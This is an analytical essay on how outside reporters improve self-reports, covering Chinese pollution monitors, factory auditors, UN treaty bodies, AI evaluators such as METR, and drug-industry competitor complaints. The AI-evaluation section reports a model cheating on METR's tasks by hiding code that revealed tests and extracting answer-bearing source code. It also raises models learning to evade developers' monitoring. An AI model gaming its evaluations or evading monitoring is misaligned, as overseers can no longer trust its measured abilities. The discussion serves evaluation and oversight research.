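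Later evidence conflicts with his conclusion. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared hourly PM2.5 readings from Chinese and American monitors in five cities between January 2015 and June 2017. They looked for hours when the usual relation between the two readings did not hold. These hours occurred more often than chance would produce and were more frequent when pollution was high, and the Chinese monitors tended to read too low at those times. Other researchers have found the two sets of readings consistent.

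If Turiel and Kaufmann are right, officials may have replaced a crude method of misreporting with one that a test around the 100 mark would miss. A more innocent explanation is that the monitors are in different places, so a thick plume of smoke can reach one before the other. That would produce brief disagreements when the air is bad, but it doesn't easily explain why the official figure was usually lower.

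### From altered figures to friendly contractors

China's central government also tried to end local officials' control over pollution figures by automating the monitors. Cities made the change on different dates, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) combines 654 comparisons of reported pollution immediately before and after it. Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent at once and stayed higher. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the earlier figures had left people underprotected.

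A change in weather or industry can't easily explain a jump in reported pollution on the day that a city automated its monitors. The new instruments might explain it, if they gave higher readings than the old ones for the same air. Even if all of the jump reflects earlier misreporting, it doesn't show that officials became more candid, because automation removed much of their control over the report. The Gujarat experiment similarly took the choice of auditor away from the factories.

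Officials could still interfere with the air reaching the sensors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes reports from China's environment ministry of people spraying water near monitoring stations to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, took it out when the readings became implausibly low, and put it back when pollution rose. Caixin's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data* (2016) reported that a string of such scandals led China to make tampering with air quality data a crime.

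In 2016 the ministry also transferred the operation of nearly all the roughly 1,500 national stations from cities to six private firms. The firms bid for groups of cities spread over several provinces, so that they would be less likely to grow close to any one local government. The ministry paid all the operating costs. These precautions resemble those in Gujarat, where auditors were assigned and paid centrally.

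Cities could still hire the same firms for other work, such as running additional monitors in industrial zones. Fisman and colleagues found that after the reform, a city became more likely to give contracts to the firm running its national stations. The probability of a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms. Before the reform, the average probability across all pairs of cities and firms in the study was 12.5 percent. The increase came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger and could still hope for promotion.

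After a city signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its stations fell by between 3.3 and 5 percent, but satellite estimates for the same places did not change. Satellites measure air near the ground imprecisely, so they might miss a small real improvement. But the cities' enforcement also gives reason to doubt that officials were cleaning up the air. After the contract, penalties for air pollution rose at plants 30 to 45 kilometres from a station and stayed about the same at plants within 15 kilometres. The distant plants were smaller on average and emitted less, so inspectors had turned to companies that mattered less to both the readings and the local economy.

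Cities did not award the contracts at random, but firms' readings neither started to fall nor rose beforehand. An earlier fall would have suggested that cities were rewarding firms that already reported low figures, and a rise would have suggested that firms were inflating their readings to extort contracts. Fisman and colleagues add that a city could have reported such extortion to the central government.

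### Does misreporting move, or was it there all along?

Skippers, taxpayers and firms all reported accurately, or corrected their reports, on items that an outsider had recorded and was prepared to check. Some of this evidence shows only that misreporting continues on items nobody checks, not that it moves there from the checked items, as people commonly worry it will. Danish taxpayers evaded mostly on income that no third party reported, but nobody has shown that they hid more of it *because* their employers reported their wages. They might have hidden just as much without those reports and evaded tax on their wages as well.

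To show that concealment shifts from checked items to unchecked ones, a researcher has to measure the unchecked item before and after the check begins. The gillnet fishery comes close to allowing this, because managers had said they would tolerate incomplete reports of discards. Reported discards of unwanted species stayed about level while reports of dolphins and seals multiplied, so there is no sign that skippers began leaving out more fish as they reported more dolphins and seals. They had little reason to, since leaving out fish would not reduce the consequences of reporting a dolphin.

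The Ecuadorian firms did have a reason to shift their misreporting from revenue to costs, since both enter the same calculation and a false cost offsets honestly reported revenue. They are also the clearest case of such a shift, because their reported costs rose in the same corrected returns as their reported revenue. Misreporting seems most likely to shift when the reporting party cares about a total and the outsider can check only part of it.

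Chinese officials wanted a single number to be low, and they found new ways to lower it as the central government closed the old ones. The new ways seem to have been less effective. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 percent when cities automated their monitors, but contracts with the monitoring firms lowered the readings by 5 percent at most. The two studies cover different periods and compare different cities, so the figures can't simply be subtracted, but they suggest that most of the gain in accuracy remained. In Ecuador, almost none of the gain remained in the figure that determined the tax.

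The type of check probably matters too. Ecuador's tax authority notified firms that their revenue was in question and sometimes told them how much it knew about. Firms that were told the amount admitted exactly that much. Danish taxpayers who received a letter knew only that they might be audited, and they reported more of the income that no outsider had recorded. The two countries' tax authorities differ so much in power that this comparison can't settle the point. A tax authority could test it by sending some firms a notice with the figure it has found and others a warning that it may audit the whole return, then comparing the profits the two groups declare.

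## How much does the outside reporter's competence matter?

Anyone who writes a self-report has to guess what an outsider could find, unless the outsider reveals how much she knows, as Ecuador's tax authority sometimes did. The guess depends on the outsider's competence as well as her honesty. Competence has four parts. *Access* is how much of the relevant evidence she can see. *Technical skill* is her ability to recognise a failing in that evidence. *Coverage* is the share of the self-reporter's conduct she examines. The *rate of false alarms* is how often she reports a failing that does not exist.

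An outside reporter's chance of finding a particular fault depends on her coverage, access and skill. Suppose she examines 80 percent of a firm's activities, gets the relevant records for half of them, and recognises a fault in three-quarters of the records that contain one. If these chances are independent, she finds a given fault with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30. In the earlier worked example, that was enough to make a firm with a minor fault candid, but a firm with a grave fault needed a chance of exposure above 0.6, even with a penalty for silence. Perfect skill alone would raise her chance only to 0.40, because she would still lack half the records. Full access alone would raise it to 0.60.

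The effect of partial coverage also depends on whether the party knows what will go unchecked. Australian analysts aimed to check only a tenth of each boat's hauls, yet skippers' reports improved when they could not tell which tenth it would be. An outsider who examines nine-tenths of a party's conduct but always leaves out the same tenth lets the party hide its worst failings there.

False alarms reduce the reward for candour. In the worked example, a firm that hid its fault lost 10 if the outsider exposed it. Suppose the outsider also wrongly accuses a fully candid firm with probability *f*, which also loses it 10. A firm with a minor fault then gains 2 − 10*f* on average from full disclosure and 4 − 10*q* from a one-sided statement that hides the fault, so full disclosure is the better choice only if *q* − *f* is above 0.2. At *q* = 0.3, the firm discloses the fault if there are no false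 alarms and hides it if *f* is 0.15. If *q* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.25, the firm does best to say nothing.

Readers also learn to discount an outsider who is often wrong, and the accused party will encourage them to. *Dissecting Stakeholder Participation in UN Human Rights Treaty Body Activities* (Takata, 2024) describes a 1991 UN review in which a committee member openly relied on an Amnesty International report. The Indian delegation called the report "one-sided and not impartial". A government can say this about an accurate report too, but the charge is more persuasive against a group with a record of mistakes.

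### Undeserved credit

A weak outside reporter can do harm beyond missing faults, because readers who overestimate its competence will trust a self-report more than they should. Suppose half of all self-reports hide a grave fault, and an outsider who would catch only 10 percent of such faults finds nothing wrong with a particular report. The chance that the report hides a fault falls only from 50 to 47 percent, but a reader who believes the outsider catches 80 percent of such faults will put it at 17 percent.

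Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) report in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* that in 2012 social auditors, who inspect working conditions for private clients, certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected international standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows that clearly violated the standard.

An overrated outside reporter may also make the party it reports on less candid. In the model of managers and analysts, a manager could hide more when investors thought an analyst would probably have discovered any bad news. If investors overestimate the analyst, the manager can hide just as much with less risk of exposure. A party that can choose its own reviewer therefore has reason to prefer a well-regarded one whose tests are weak.

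### What factory auditors record

Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009, using records from one of the world's largest social auditing companies. The auditors checked factories against clients' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and fire safety, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare what different teams recorded at the same factory.

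| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| One more training course for the team's best-trained member | +0.14 |
| All-female team instead of all-male | +0.35 |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | nearly +0.5 |
| A team member had audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | −0.6 |

The training courses taught practical skills, such as how to interpret national labour law and spot a falsified payroll. Seven extra courses were associated with about one more recorded violation. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference. Teams with longer-serving members recorded more violations, but each additional year of service added less, and the rounded estimates imply that the increase stopped after roughly seven to eleven years.

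Auditors told the researchers that factories tend to have female workers and male managers, and that the women speak more openly to female auditors. If so, teams that include women may find more violations partly because workers tell them more. Short and colleagues also cite research suggesting that women follow rules more strictly at work, in which case all-male teams may have seen the same violations but reported fewer of them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

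The auditing company assigned staff mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, so it probably did not send its best teams to the worst factories. More seriously, nobody measured the true number of violations. The study had no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks, and a longer list may contain trivial or mistaken entries. Some research on government inspectors suggests that newcomers cite everything because they can't judge which violations are dangerous. The training result is easier to trust, since courses on detecting falsified payrolls should help auditors find real violations.

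The differences are also modest. Having the buyer pay was associated with as many extra violations as about four training courses. In Gujarat, the auditors had the technical qualifications the state required, but many still invented their readings until their incentives changed. Skill seems to improve an outside report when the auditor is free to use it, but it can't make up for a client who wants a clean result.

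At each factory, the number of recorded violations fell from one audit to the next, and the fourth audit found nearly three fewer than the first. Factories may have fixed the problems, or their managers may have learned what auditors look for. In the second case, repeated audits of the same items would gradually catch a smaller share of violations, even if the auditors' skill stayed the same.

### What treaty bodies' informants know

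UN treaty bodies get information from several kinds of outsiders, who differ more in access and coverage than factory auditors do. Takata argues that local non-governmental organisations usually have the most recent and detailed information about a particular abuse. But no central body certifies their reliability, some countries have few of them, and their members may face reprisals. International groups can fill some gaps, though they choose which countries and issues to cover.

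National human rights institutions have stronger formal access. Their global alliance gives "A status" to those that largely meet international standards of independence, pluralism and effectiveness. They are supposed to have legal powers to demand documents and inspect public premises, and a mandate covering all human rights. However, they are part of the state and often short of money. Takata thinks they may limit their criticism to what the government will tolerate.

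Some countries also have a body that specialises in monitoring places of detention. An optional protocol to the Convention against Torture requires governments that join it to set one up within a year. The body's monitors should be able to enter every part of a prison, read the records and, ideally, talk to prisoners in private. *(Semi)independent Human Rights Advocates* (Heintze, 2025) describes how a German prisoner used such a body's report on random strip searches as evidence at the European Court of Human Rights, which awarded him €12,000 in 2020. But governments decide how much power these monitors get. Many of the protocol's 94 parties missed the deadline by years, and some still have no such body.

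Cities are a less common source of outside reports. Haddad and Cui (2021), in *Localizing rights compliance*, argue that treaty bodies should invite cities to submit shadow reports, as Berkeley in California has done. A city has firsthand information about local services and can disagree with the national government. It presumably knows little about conditions beyond its boundaries, such as those in federal prisons.

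Takata used records from three recent sessions of each of three committees to count how often members relied on outside information when they questioned governments. The figures cover 26 reviews in which both non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and a national institution took part.

| Committee | NGO reports | National institutions' reports | References to NGOs | References to national institutions | References with no source given |
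|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and political rights | 93 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 141 |
| Racial discrimination | 38 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 65 |
| Women's rights | 70 | 13 | 2 | 9 | 45 |

Members openly referred to national institutions about once for every two reports those institutions submitted, and to NGOs about once for every twenty NGO reports. This gap may not reflect how much members relied on each, because they gave no source for 91 percent of their references. They have good reason not to name an NGO, since doing so can expose it to reprisals or start an argument about its reliability. If NGOs supplied about 40 percent of the unsourced information and national institutions supplied none, members would have used both equally often per report submitted.

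NGOs also had far wider coverage. They reported on almost every country that the committees examined, while national institutions reported on only about half.

The balance shifts toward NGOs when a committee needs to know about the laws of many countries. Takata also examined how the committee on civil and political rights drafted two *general comments*, documents that interpret a treaty right for all countries. In the draft on the right to life, members referred to NGOs 104 times and to national institutions twice. In the draft on peaceful assembly, the figures were 176 and 6. Large international groups can compare laws across many countries, while most national institutions know only their own.

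None of these counts measures what governments wrote in their own reports. A government has more reason to fear a monitor who can open prison records than a group that depends on letters from prisoners. Creamer and Simmons found no clear link between national institutions and candour in their regression. That doesn't rule out an effect from stronger monitors, because their variable recorded only whether an institution existed and may have combined strong monitors with weak ones.

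### What AI evaluators could see

Third-party evaluators of AI depend on developers for most of their access. METR, a nonprofit, has evaluated models from the largest developers for years. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it free use of their models.

In 2025 METR mostly examined single models and documents. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, and planned to start assessing whole companies (METR, 2025). Four pieces of work from 2026 show how much the terms of access can vary.

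| Subject | Dates | What the evaluators could use | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March | the most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | no important redactions beyond those the report notes |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | published 26 June | the final model and a "railfree" version, with raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
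| OpenAI's internal monitoring system | 21 July to 11 August | internal code, documents and some technical staff | a broad public summary, which OpenAI could redact |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | internal data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Anthropic could redact anything not public |

The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). "Raw reasoning" is the text a model produces while it works towards an answer. Developers often hide this text from customers.

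For the monitoring review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the evaluators agreed that the public would get only a summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

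A developer who expects this kind of review has more reason to expect that its omissions will be found than that they will be made public. If an evaluator finds 80 percent of the omissions but can publish only a quarter of what she finds, the chance that an omission becomes public is 20 percent. A small group with little access could match that by finding 20 percent of the omissions, if it were free to publish everything it found.

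In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether their findings depended on the redacted material. They wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. This was a partial remedy, since readers could at least discount the conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

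### What access and skill added at Anthropic

METR's main finding was that Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's earlier system card for a smaller model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated 1.9 from the same kind of test scores, and attributes the difference to data on unreleased models. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates differ by much less than the margin of error. Even so, an outsider who could test only released models would have missed the most recent evidence.

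Access also let METR compare two versions of the same self-report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary (Brinsa, 2026), gives the wording of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

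The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No outsider, however skilled, could have found the omission by reading only the public text.

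Skill mattered more in METR's review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answers, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed.

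This is one of the few cases in which an outsider's criticism seems likely to have directly changed the text of a self-report. It is better evidence of improved accuracy than of improved candour, since the miscount may have been an ordinary mistake. A reviewer who knew less about surveys might have endorsed the figures.

A skilled evaluator also raises fewer false alarms. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that its newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little thought and one person's gain in speed does not carry over to the whole company.

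METR's long dealings with a few developers could lead it to report fewer problems. Factory auditors recorded slightly fewer violations when they returned to a factory they had already audited, but nobody has measured this effect among AI evaluators.

### A skilled evaluator at the limit of its test

METR's best-known measure of an AI model is its *time horizon*, the length of software task at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by timing skilled people as they complete it. The method needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

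The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the horizon was about 11.3 hours (95 percent interval, 5 to 40) when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does. The estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when METR discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

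An evaluator who missed the cheating would have published the highest figure and raised a false alarm about the model's ability. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure could instead understate that ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating.

The test itself was partly at fault. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment as cheating, and it believes the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. If an AI agent escapes a badly configured test and attacks someone else's system, the damage can be worse than a wrong score. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, METR (2026) said in August that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

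METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on test scores that OpenAI had shared. When its own measurement failed, METR relied partly on the developer's figures, much as GAO's prison audit relied on the Bureau of Prisons' data.

METR was frank about these limits. It said that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, but that METR had changed none of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also wrote that tests before release could not establish whether a model had merely learned to evade the developer's monitoring, and that finding out would take deep access to internal systems.

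Readers may miss such warnings when a chart looks precise. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that experts have accepted METR's measure because of "a sheen of rigor", although its tasks are unrealistic and its sample of human testers is small and biased. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports part of this criticism. It found that plausible errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend deserves more trust than any single model's score.

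METR updated its tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgement. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This wider coverage makes it harder for a developer to present high scores on easily checked tasks as evidence of general ability. But people have to score the new tasks, so the results depend more on the evaluators' judgement.

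### Can an inexpert outsider help by asking a question?

An outsider with no special access or skill can still ask a question in public. The party being asked then has to answer, refuse or lie, and readers learn something from each response. If this works, even a group that can't run a test or read a company's code could make self-reports more candid.

Some of the earlier evidence supports this. In the laboratory experiment, participants reported about twice as many accidents when they had to answer a direct question, and asking it took no expertise. Similarly, a treaty committee can put an NGO's allegation to a government, and the NGO needs less skill to make the allegation than to prove it.

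But participants who had to answer still concealed most of their accidents. The American government also evaded a direct question about isolation in its prisons, and readers could tell because GAO had published a count.

Most Ecuadorian firms ignored the tax authority's notices, although the authority had better information than most campaigners do. Danish taxpayers did respond to letters, but they knew the sender could audit them. In both countries, people seem to have reacted less to the message than to what they thought would happen if they ignored it or gave a false answer.

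Anthropic's response to METR is not a good test of the argument either. After METR published its assessment, McCandlish promised that the company would release its own analysis of how fast its research was progressing. But METR is an expert evaluator that had spent 11 weeks with internal data, and Anthropic might have published the analysis anyway.

An outsider without expertise probably does best by asking questions that have short, definite answers. Anyone can ask a developer how many dangerous-capability tests it ran on a model and how many of the results its system card leaves out. If the developer refuses to answer, readers have some reason to be suspicious. If it says it left out none, only someone with access to its test records can check.

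## Does it matter if the outside reporter is a competitor?

Competitors often have the skill to spot a fault without help. A drug company's scientists can read another company's advertisement and see that it claims more than the trials found, and a software firm's engineers can take a rival's program apart to look for flaws. Competitors also have a motive that most outsiders lack, because customers who leave the exposed company may come to them. In Gujarat, by contrast, an auditor who reported a violation honestly risked losing a client.

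The same motive can distort what a competitor reports. The competitor may exaggerate, criticize only the faults it doesn't share, or keep quiet because the other company could retaliate.

### When opposed interests bring out the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between interested parties gives a decision-maker all the relevant information, assuming that the information they provide is verifiable. If she is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the issues and the parties' preferences, competition may be unnecessary, because she can infer enough from one party's silence, as in the unravelling argument. If she is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for sophistication and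 prior knowledge.

Suppose a doctor is choosing between two painkillers, one that raises blood pressure and one that causes drowsiness. She doesn't know about either side effect, but she believes any claim she can verify. Each manufacturer has reason to tell her about the other drug's side effect, so she learns about both without knowing what to ask. If only one company sold painkillers, she would have to notice that its leaflet didn't mention blood pressure and wonder why.

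If both drugs also cause stomach bleeding, neither manufacturer gains by telling the doctor, since she might switch her patients to another treatment. As Gentzkow and Kamenica describe Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties reveal everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. That condition fails here. A company that sells a different treatment for pain would want the doctor to know about the bleeding. On faults that a whole industry shares, a competitor with a different technology is therefore a better informant than one with a similar product.

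The model describes what the decision-maker learns, and she can learn all of it from the rival. A rival's report, like an analyst's forecasts, may replace the manufacturer's own disclosure.

### Why an advocate may search harder than a neutral investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two partisans may gather more evidence for a decision-maker than one neutral investigator would. Their argument applies when she can't observe how hard an investigator works and can base his reward only on her decision.

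In this example, a regulator may tighten a rule, loosen it or leave it alone. She leaves it alone if she sees no evidence or equally good evidence on both sides. Searching for evidence on either side takes effort and succeeds with probability *x*, which is 0.4 here.

A neutral investigator gets a bonus if the rule changes in either direction. If he searches on one side, he has a 40 percent chance of the bonus. If he searches on both, the rule changes only when exactly one search succeeds, so his chance is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48 percent. The second search takes as much work as the first but adds only 8 percentage points, so he will probably skip it. If he did search both sides and found evidence on each, he would have reason to hide the evidence for one side.

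If the regulator instead appoints two advocates and pays each only if the rule moves in his direction, an advocate who doesn't search has no chance of a reward. One who searches is rewarded when he finds something and his opponent does not, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent. In general, searching adds *x*(1 − *x*) to an advocate's chance of a reward. The second search adds only *x*(1 − 2*x*) to the neutral investigator's chance, and lowers it when *x* is above one half.

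The market rewards a competitor for reporting a rival's faults, much as a regulator rewards an advocate, so the regulator doesn't have to pay. But the argument holds only if each side has an advocate. A company will reliably defend its own product and look for faults in a rival's, but no competitor does either when the whole industry has the same fault.

### Truces and false accusations

Companies that compete for years can also learn not to expose each other's misleading claims. In a simple example, two companies each make one misleading claim a year. A company gains 4 by exposing the other's claim and loses 6 when its own is exposed. The first company to expose the other gains 4 that year. If the other retaliates and both then expose each other every year, each loses a net 2 a year, and the first company's gain is gone after two more years. Companies that expect to be in business for decades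 may therefore tolerate each other's misleading claims without agreeing to do so.

Such a truce would be harder to keep among many companies. A newcomer with few products to attack has little to fear from retaliation, and a company about to leave the market has even less. But while the truce lasts, a regulator who relies on competitors will receive no reports and may conclude that the industry is not hiding any problems.

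The opposite risk is that competitors make false accusations, which can be profitable for as long as customers believe them. One remedy is to charge companies for complaints that fail, as the drug industry does in Britain and Sweden.

### Drug companies that report each other

In the United Kingdom and Sweden, the pharmaceutical industry polices its own advertising through bodies that its trade associations set up. Their codes require claims to be accurate and not misleading. An advertisement is a company's account of its own product, so leaving out a known risk is selective disclosure. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) examined every complaint these bodies registered from 2004 to 2012.

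A company that objects to a competitor's advertisement must normally try to settle the dispute privately before it complains. If it then complains and loses, it pays the administrative charge that the other company would have paid. At the time of the study, the charge was about €3,600 for each matter in Britain and between €4,500 and €15,800 for most cases in Sweden. Doctors, patients and other outsiders can complain directly and pay nothing if they lose.

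| Source of complaint, 2004–2012 | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Other drug companies | 243 (26%) | 255 (28%) |
| Health professionals | 370 (40%) | 68 (7%) |
| Other individuals, including employees | 192 (21%) | 34 (4%) |
| Government medicines regulator | 7 (1%) | 99 (11%) |
| The industry body's own monitoring | 2 (0.2%) | 430 (47%) |
| Other sources | 119 (13%) | 30 (3%) |
| Total | 933 | 916 |

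Competitors made 27 or 28 complaints a year in each country. They seem to have left many violations unreported in Sweden, where companies have to send copies of their advertisements to an examiner, a physician whom the trade association appoints. His checks led to far more cases than competitors' complaints did. Competitors may have missed some of these violations, settled others in private, or thought a complaint wasn't worth the trouble.

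It is harder to say whether competitors' complaints succeed more often than other people's. The industry bodies classed nearly a fifth of the cases they upheld as serious. Of Britain's 110 serious rulings, 44 came from complaints made in the name of the industry body's director, 22 from health professionals and 21 from other individuals. That leaves about 23 for competitors and everyone else, or roughly one for every ten competitor complaints. The rate was about one in 17 for health professionals and one in nine for other individuals. The comparison is rough because some cases had several complainants, and the director's cases include broken promises to withdraw an advertisement, which competitors may have pointed out. Still, these figures don't suggest that competitors were much better than other complainants at finding the worst violations.

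Competitors did much better at reporting one technical violation, *off-label* promotion, which means recommending a drug for a disease, group of patients or dose that the regulator has not approved. Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation*, found 74 cases from 2003 to 2012 in which the British body ruled that a company had done this. Competitors had started 42 of them and health professionals 16, although most of the advertising was aimed at health professionals. Doctors may not know exactly what a drug's licence covers, Vilhelmsson and colleagues suggest, while a competitor's staff have every reason to learn it.

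### What competitors couldn't see

Nearly all of these British cases concerned promotion that anyone in the trade could see. Of the 72 cases about promotion aimed at prescribers, 70 involved printed material such as journal advertisements, letters and leaflets.

Vilhelmsson and colleagues compared the 74 British cases with 41 complaints by whistleblowers in the United States, most of whom would have known about their companies' internal practices. Thirty-seven of the American complaints described practices directed at the company's own staff, such as incentives to sell a drug for unapproved uses. Only two of the British cases did, and both began with anonymous employees.

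Eight of the British cases involved the same drug and the same unapproved use as an American case. In 2007, the British body ruled against an advertisement for Risperdal, an antipsychotic, that showed a lone female figure in a playground with a doll behind her. The text urged doctors to "prescribe early", although the company had not studied the drug in anyone under 18. The charge was £2,500. In the United States, prosecutors alleged that the manufacturer had made sales for children and adolescents a business goal and had paid doctors speaking fees to encourage prescriptions. The company settled that case, which also covered other conduct, for $2.2 billion in 2013.

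The comparison is limited because the American accounts are largely allegations that companies settled, while the British ones are final rulings. Companies may also have behaved differently in the two countries, since drug advertising to the public is illegal in Britain and American insurers have more influence over what doctors prescribe. But internal sales campaigns are unlikely to have been almost unknown in Britain. More plausibly, competitors reported what they could see, and the British body seldom looked beyond the evidence that the two sides gave it.

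### Did the threat of complaints make companies admit more?

The British body halves the charge for a company that reports its own violation, but only four of the 74 off-label cases began with a voluntary admission. Low charges are one likely explanation, since they give a company little reason to confess even when exposure is likely. The companies in these cases paid about £260,000 in total over ten years, and the charge for a violation was typically less than the price of a single printed advertisement. Nineteen of the 43 companies broke the rule on off-label promotion more than once.

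The private talks may also keep admissions out of public view. Zetterqvist and colleagues point out that if a company stops a misleading campaign after a competitor objects, there is no case report and the public will probably never learn of it. The advertising improves, but doctors who believed the earlier claims may never get a correction.

Competitors in Britain now complain much less than they used to. The *Annual Report 2025* of the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), the British industry body, lists how many cases of each kind went forward.

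| Year of complaint | Complaints by competitors | Voluntary admissions | All cases that went forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 9 | 130 |
| 2024 | 5 | 4 | 119 |
| 2025 | 9 | 4 | 100 |

The earlier average of 27 a year included complaints that went no further, but this can explain little of the decline, because competitors made only ten complaints in 2025. The counts are consistent with companies settling more disputes in private, advertising more carefully, or observing a truce of the kind described above. Voluntary admissions fell while competitors' complaints rose, so the counts don't show that these complaints make companies confess, but the numbers are too small to show the opposite.

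The complaints that competitors do make seem well prepared. Nine of their ten complaints in 2025 went forward, compared with half of the other complaints about drug companies. That could be because of competitors' expertise, the risk of having to pay the charge, or the private talks, which let the accused company clear up a misunderstanding first.

A low number of complaints can also be a sign of a weak system. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*, a study of two Canadian codes, found few complaints and even fewer that succeeded. It attributes this to closed administration, poor monitoring and weak penalties.

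### Farm subsidies and software flaws

Governments compete too, and the World Trade Organization lets them correct each other's reports. Members must tell one another how much they subsidise their farmers. A member that thinks another's report is missing or wrong can file its own version, called a *counter-notification*. In 2018 the United States, which exports wheat and rice, filed one about India's price support for those crops. It calculated that India was far above its permitted limit, though India had reported being below it.

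Much of the gap arose because the United States counted the whole crop as eligible for the supported price, while India counted only the grain its government bought. As with the figures on solitary confinement in American prisons, each side could defend its number under its own definition, and a reader needed a neutral authority to say which definition the rules required.

India later reported that its support for rice in 2018–19 had exceeded the limit even by its own method. Pressure from the American filing may have prompted this admission, but the legal protection India stood to gain explains it at least as well. India wanted to use a clause that shields some food programmes from legal challenge, and a country can use it only after reporting that it has exceeded its limit or is at risk of doing so. India did not adopt the American method, and the United States and other exporters filed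 further counter-notifications on the same crops.

Software companies can settle many such disputes by running a program. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, looks for flaws in widely used software, including products that compete with Google's. It reports each flaw privately to the software's maker and normally publishes the details after 90 days, even if the maker has not fixed it. The same policy applies to Google's own products. As under the British drug code, the companies first deal with each other privately, but the deadline prevents them from keeping the matter private indefinitely.

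The deadline can cause harm, because attackers also read the published details. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release its fix, and Microsoft complained that Google had put its customers at risk. But neither company disputed that the flaw existed. A researcher can usually supply code that triggers a flaw, so the company can check the report by running it.

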